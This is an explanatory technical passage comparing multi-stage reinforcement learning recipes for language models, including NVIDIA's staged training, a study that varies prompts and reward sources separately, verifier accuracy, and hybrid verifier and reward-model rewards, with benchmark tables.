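### What each stage changed

The table tracks the 8-billion-parameter policy that can answer with or without extended reasoning. IFEval measures whether responses follow exact instructions, LiveCodeBench tests competitive programming, and SWE-bench tests software repair.

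| After | Arena-Hard | IFEval | AIME25 | LiveCodeBench v6 | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 | 26.1 |
| RLHF | 90.1 | 50.1 | 75.0 | 67.2 | 28.2 |
| Instruction following | 88.0 | 90.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 | 28.3 |
| Maths | 87.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 | 67.4 | 30.6 |
| Coding | 87.8 | 90.7 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 31.6 |
| Software repair | 87.9 | 90.2 | 80.1 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

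RLHF produced 10.5 of the 14.4 points gained on LiveCodeBench, even though its prompts included no competitive programming. Wang and colleagues attribute this to shorter, less repetitive responses, which leave more room to finish a solution within the length limit. When the policy reasoned at length, the reward model received only the final answer. If the policy reached the limit before giving one, the reward model scored the unfinished text, usually low, so training discouraged rambling.

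RLHF also lowered the policy's IFEval score by 20.7 points. The reward model gave higher scores to qualities that people like, which can conflict with strict rules such as those on word count. The next stage raised the score by more than RLHF had lowered it.

NVIDIA had first tried maths and coding before RLHF. It changed the order because policies that had gone through RLHF started maths training from a higher level and needed fewer steps. The later stages lowered the Arena-Hard score by at most 3.1 points. These results don't show whether one mixed stage with the same rewards would have worked as well.

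NVIDIA has since changed the order again. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) says the best order is "not a universal constant" and puts instruction following first, with RLHF after it and coding near the end. The new RLHF stage uses a generative reward model, which the earlier paper had suggested might avoid the loss, and has a negligible effect on instruction following. But the new stage also ran for about 30 steps with a KL penalty, compared with about 800 steps without one, so the reward model may not be the only reason. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last, so its position differs across the three recipes.

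### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Each of NVIDIA's stages changed both the prompts and the source of the reward, so we can't tell from its results which change mattered. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the two separately. They drew 5,000 prompts from each of three sources: competition maths, questions from the web (mostly science), and open-ended chat. A program checked the maths answers, and a small language model compared answers to the web questions with reference answers. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model could score responses to prompts from any of the three sources.

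Every run used PPO with the same settings and no KL penalty. No run paired chat prompts with a verifier, because chat prompts have no reference answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base. Before training, the model scored 71.6 on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and 4.3 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures conversation and adjusts for length.

| Prompts | MATH500, verifier | MATH500, reward model | AlpacaEval, verifier | AlpacaEval, reward model |
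|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 79.8 | 78.8 | 29.9 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | 77.6 | 78.6 | 35.1 | 47.8 |
| Chat | – | 79.2 | – | 61.2 |

The maths results barely depend on either choice. For conversation, the reward model did better on the same prompts, and its advantage grew when the prompts allowed more varied responses.

The next table compares three of these combinations on every base model. The AIME score is the average over three years of the competition. HumanEval and MBPP test coding.

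| Policy and training | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B-Base** | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| **Qwen3-8B-Base** | 68.4 | 8.5 | 32.9 | 43.1 | 14.2 | 45.6 |
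| Maths, verifier | 82.4 | 13.5 | 87.2 | 65.7 | 35.6 | 69.0 |
| Maths, reward model | 79.8 | 14.9 | 88.4 | 66.4 | 39.1 | 74.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 81.0 | 15.7 | 90.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 85.1 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct** | 43.6 | 2.8 | 54.9 | 51.4 | 20.8 | 26.0 |
| Maths, verifier | 46.8 | 3.5 | 56.7 | 56.6 | 23.3 | 27.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 47.8 | 3.7 | 56.1 | 54.4 | 29.9 | 31.4 |
| Chat, reward model | 47.2 | 2.5 | 56.7 | 51.6 | 35.1 | 45.9 |

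For all three policies, training on chat prompts with the reward model either beat training on maths prompts with the verifier on MATH500 or came within 1.4 points of it. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about maths, so practice at maths is unlikely to explain this result. Practice might explain part of the coding gain, because 24% of the chat prompts were about technology and computing.

The coding gains are much smaller for the Llama model, which had already learned to follow instructions. Chat training raised its HumanEval score by 1.8 points and its MBPP score by 0.2. Much of the Qwen models' coding improvement may therefore come from learning to answer requests in a usable form, which almost any training would teach. The maths gain includes better reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, chat training cut reasoning errors on MATH500 from 26.6% of answers to 20.0%, and formatting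 errors had been rare from the start.

Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged the main results, but the chat-trained policy kept its lead in conversation when Yin and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash rejudge three of the 4-billion-parameter runs. It scored 21.9 on AlpacaEval, compared with 8.9 for the policy trained on maths with a verifier.

### One reward model or two sources on the same prompts

Yin and colleagues also directly compared a single reward model with a divided system. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on half maths and half chat. The reward model scored everything in one version, which they ran twice, and a verifier scored the maths in the other.

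| Test | One reward model, run 1 | One reward model, run 2 | Verifier for maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 80.6 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| AIME | 14.4 | 12.9 | 14.1 |
| MBPP | 56.6 | 56.6 | 59.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 52.5 | 54.0 | 46.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 76.6 | 76.3 |

The paper concludes from its main comparison, which uses run 2, that the verifier helps a little on competition maths. That advantage disappears in a comparison with run 1. The verifier's lead on MBPP and its deficit on AlpacaEval are larger than the differences between the two runs, although the divided version was run only once.

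The deficit may come from the scale of the rewards. In the version that split the prompts, Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's 0 and 1. A related Skywork model's scores for chosen and rejected responses differed by an average of about 4 to 7 points on each of Amazon's three prompt sets. If the gaps here were similar, dividing by 20 would shrink them to between 0.2 and 0.35, while right and wrong maths answers would still be 1 point apart. The chat prompts would then have had less influence on the policy. Training a version with the spread of the two rewards matched could test this.

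This is a controlled experiment on a small policy, and no full open training recipe from 2026 appears to have made the same comparison. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* and Amazon's recipe both divide training between sources of reward, but they report results for successive training stages.

### Do the two studies conflict?

In both, training with a reward model on general prompts also improved maths and coding. The reward model doesn't need to be good at scoring maths for this to happen, because it rarely has to score any. A policy that learns from chat to write complete, orderly answers can do the same in algebra.

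The two studies disagree about maths prompts scored by a reward model. These prompts lowered the AIME25 score of NVIDIA's policy by 2%. In the other study, replacing the verifier with the reward model on maths prompts lowered the smaller Qwen policy's AIME score by 1.8 points and raised the larger one's by 1.4.

Differences between the policies could explain this. NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter policy solved 73% of AIME25 problems before reinforcement learning, while the Qwen policies solved about 8% of their AIME problems. Many of a weak policy's mistakes are probably easy to spot, so even an imperfect reward model can help it improve. A strong policy's wrong solutions may look as convincing as its right ones. NVIDIA's reward model also had less information, since its input left out the reasoning before the final answer.

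Training length also matters, because a policy needs time to find and exploit a reward model's errors. NVIDIA's final RLHF stage scored about 820,000 responses, compared with about 61,000 in each run by Yin and colleagues. The results from Yin and colleagues show that a developer who uses a verifier for maths should still train on chat with a reward model. However, their runs were too short to show that a reward model can safely score maths throughout a long run with a strong policy.

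### Sorting the prompts

Deciding where each prompt belongs is easy when the prompts arrive in separate datasets, as in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, where each of three reward models has its own prompt set. With a mixed collection, a label such as "maths" isn't enough. NVIDIA removed multiple-choice questions from its maths stage because a policy can guess the answers. It also removed multi-part questions and proofs, whose correctness is hard to check. It had also removed maths from RLHF, so a request for a proof belonged in neither stage.

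Some problems with a definite answer are also hard to check, because the answer can take many forms. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on 750 responses to 250 such problems. The last column gives Rad and colleagues' measure J, the difference between the two shares.

| Checker | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest program | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
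| Math-Verify library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| Best program | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, scores of 3 or more | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |

The reward model tells right answers from wrong ones better than two of the three verifiers do, so whether to send these problems to a verifier depends on which one is available.

Agreement with a trusted grader doesn't reliably identify the best verifier for training either. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used language models as verifiers to train policies on tasks that answer keys only partly cover, such as health questions. The verifier that agreed most with the strongest graders did not consistently produce the best policy. Two methods of choosing a verifier would have cut grading costs by about 99%, with average losses of 1 to 3 points, though some losses were larger.

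### Repairing what a later stage undoes

Training in stages keeps rewards from different sources out of the same batch, but a later stage can undo an earlier one. When Yin and colleagues followed chat training with a maths stage, the AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. Putting maths first gave an AlpacaEval score of 48.8, but also the highest MATH500 score of the 4-billion-parameter runs, 83.2. Each sequence used twice as much training as a single stage.

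*Nemotron-Cascade 2* adds a stage to repair such losses. The team saves the version of the policy that is strongest in each domain and uses these versions as teachers. The current policy writes a response, and each token gets the advantage

log(teacher's probability) − log(policy's probability).

Training makes a token more probable when the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the policy does. This gives the policy a signal at every token without any reward scores, so compressed scores can't weaken it. On Arena-Hard v2, 52 steps of this training raised the result on hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5, and on creative writing from 40.6 to 71.0. RLHF from the same starting point reached 80.7 on hard prompts and 71.2 on creative writing after 160 steps. But one of the teachers had already gone through RLHF, and the 52 steps don't include that training.

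### Requests that need both kinds of reward

Many requests have one part that a program can check and another that it can't. A user might want a summary in under 300 words that is also well written. With a verifier alone, a clumsy summary earns full marks if it is short enough. For its policies that always reason at length, NVIDIA therefore combined the two rewards in the instruction-following stage:

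reward = 1 + σ(normalised reward-model score) if the response obeys the rule, and 0 otherwise.

The normalised score is what the GRPO advantage would be if the reward model's scores were the only reward. Suppose four summaries get the scores from the earlier example, but A, the best-written one, is too long.

| | A (too long) | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
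| GRPO advantage, reward model only | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| GRPO advantage, verifier only | −1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Combined reward | 0 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| GRPO advantage, combined | −1.69 | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.25 |

Used alone, the reward model reinforces A, the summary that breaks the rule, and the verifier gives B, C and D the same score. The combined reward discourages A and still favours the best of the other three. The normalisation also cancels any score compression, though as usual it can amplify noise.

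Tao and colleagues use a similar method for maths, after finding that simply blending the two rewards made training unstable. They rescale the reward model's scores to a narrow range around 0 for responses the verifier rejects and around 1 for those it accepts, so a rejected response can't score above an accepted one. On problems with hard-to-check answers, a policy built on Qwen3-4B-Base scored 66.3 with this method, compared with 57.1 for the verifier alone and 54.6 for the reward model alone.

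The method also gives the policy something to learn from when the verifier rejects every response in a group, but this is also where the reward model's errors can mislead the policy most. Keeping the scores in a narrow range doesn't limit the effect of those errors if GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because the division scales the differences between scores back up.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) applies the same idea to open-ended requests in general. Before training, the method generates a list of criteria for each prompt, along with programs to check any strict rules. The reward combines the results from both with a separate score for overall quality, so a prompt doesn't have to be assigned to a single source of reward.

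None of these methods fully handles a request for a correct and well-explained proof. A program that compares final answers can't check the steps, so a learned judge has to assess the proof's correctness as well as its explanation. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that RLHF with its generative reward model improved results on maths and coding tasks without checkable answers. It measured this gain on Arena-Hard v2, which scores whole responses by comparison, so the gain could reflect sounder solutions or clearer explanations.
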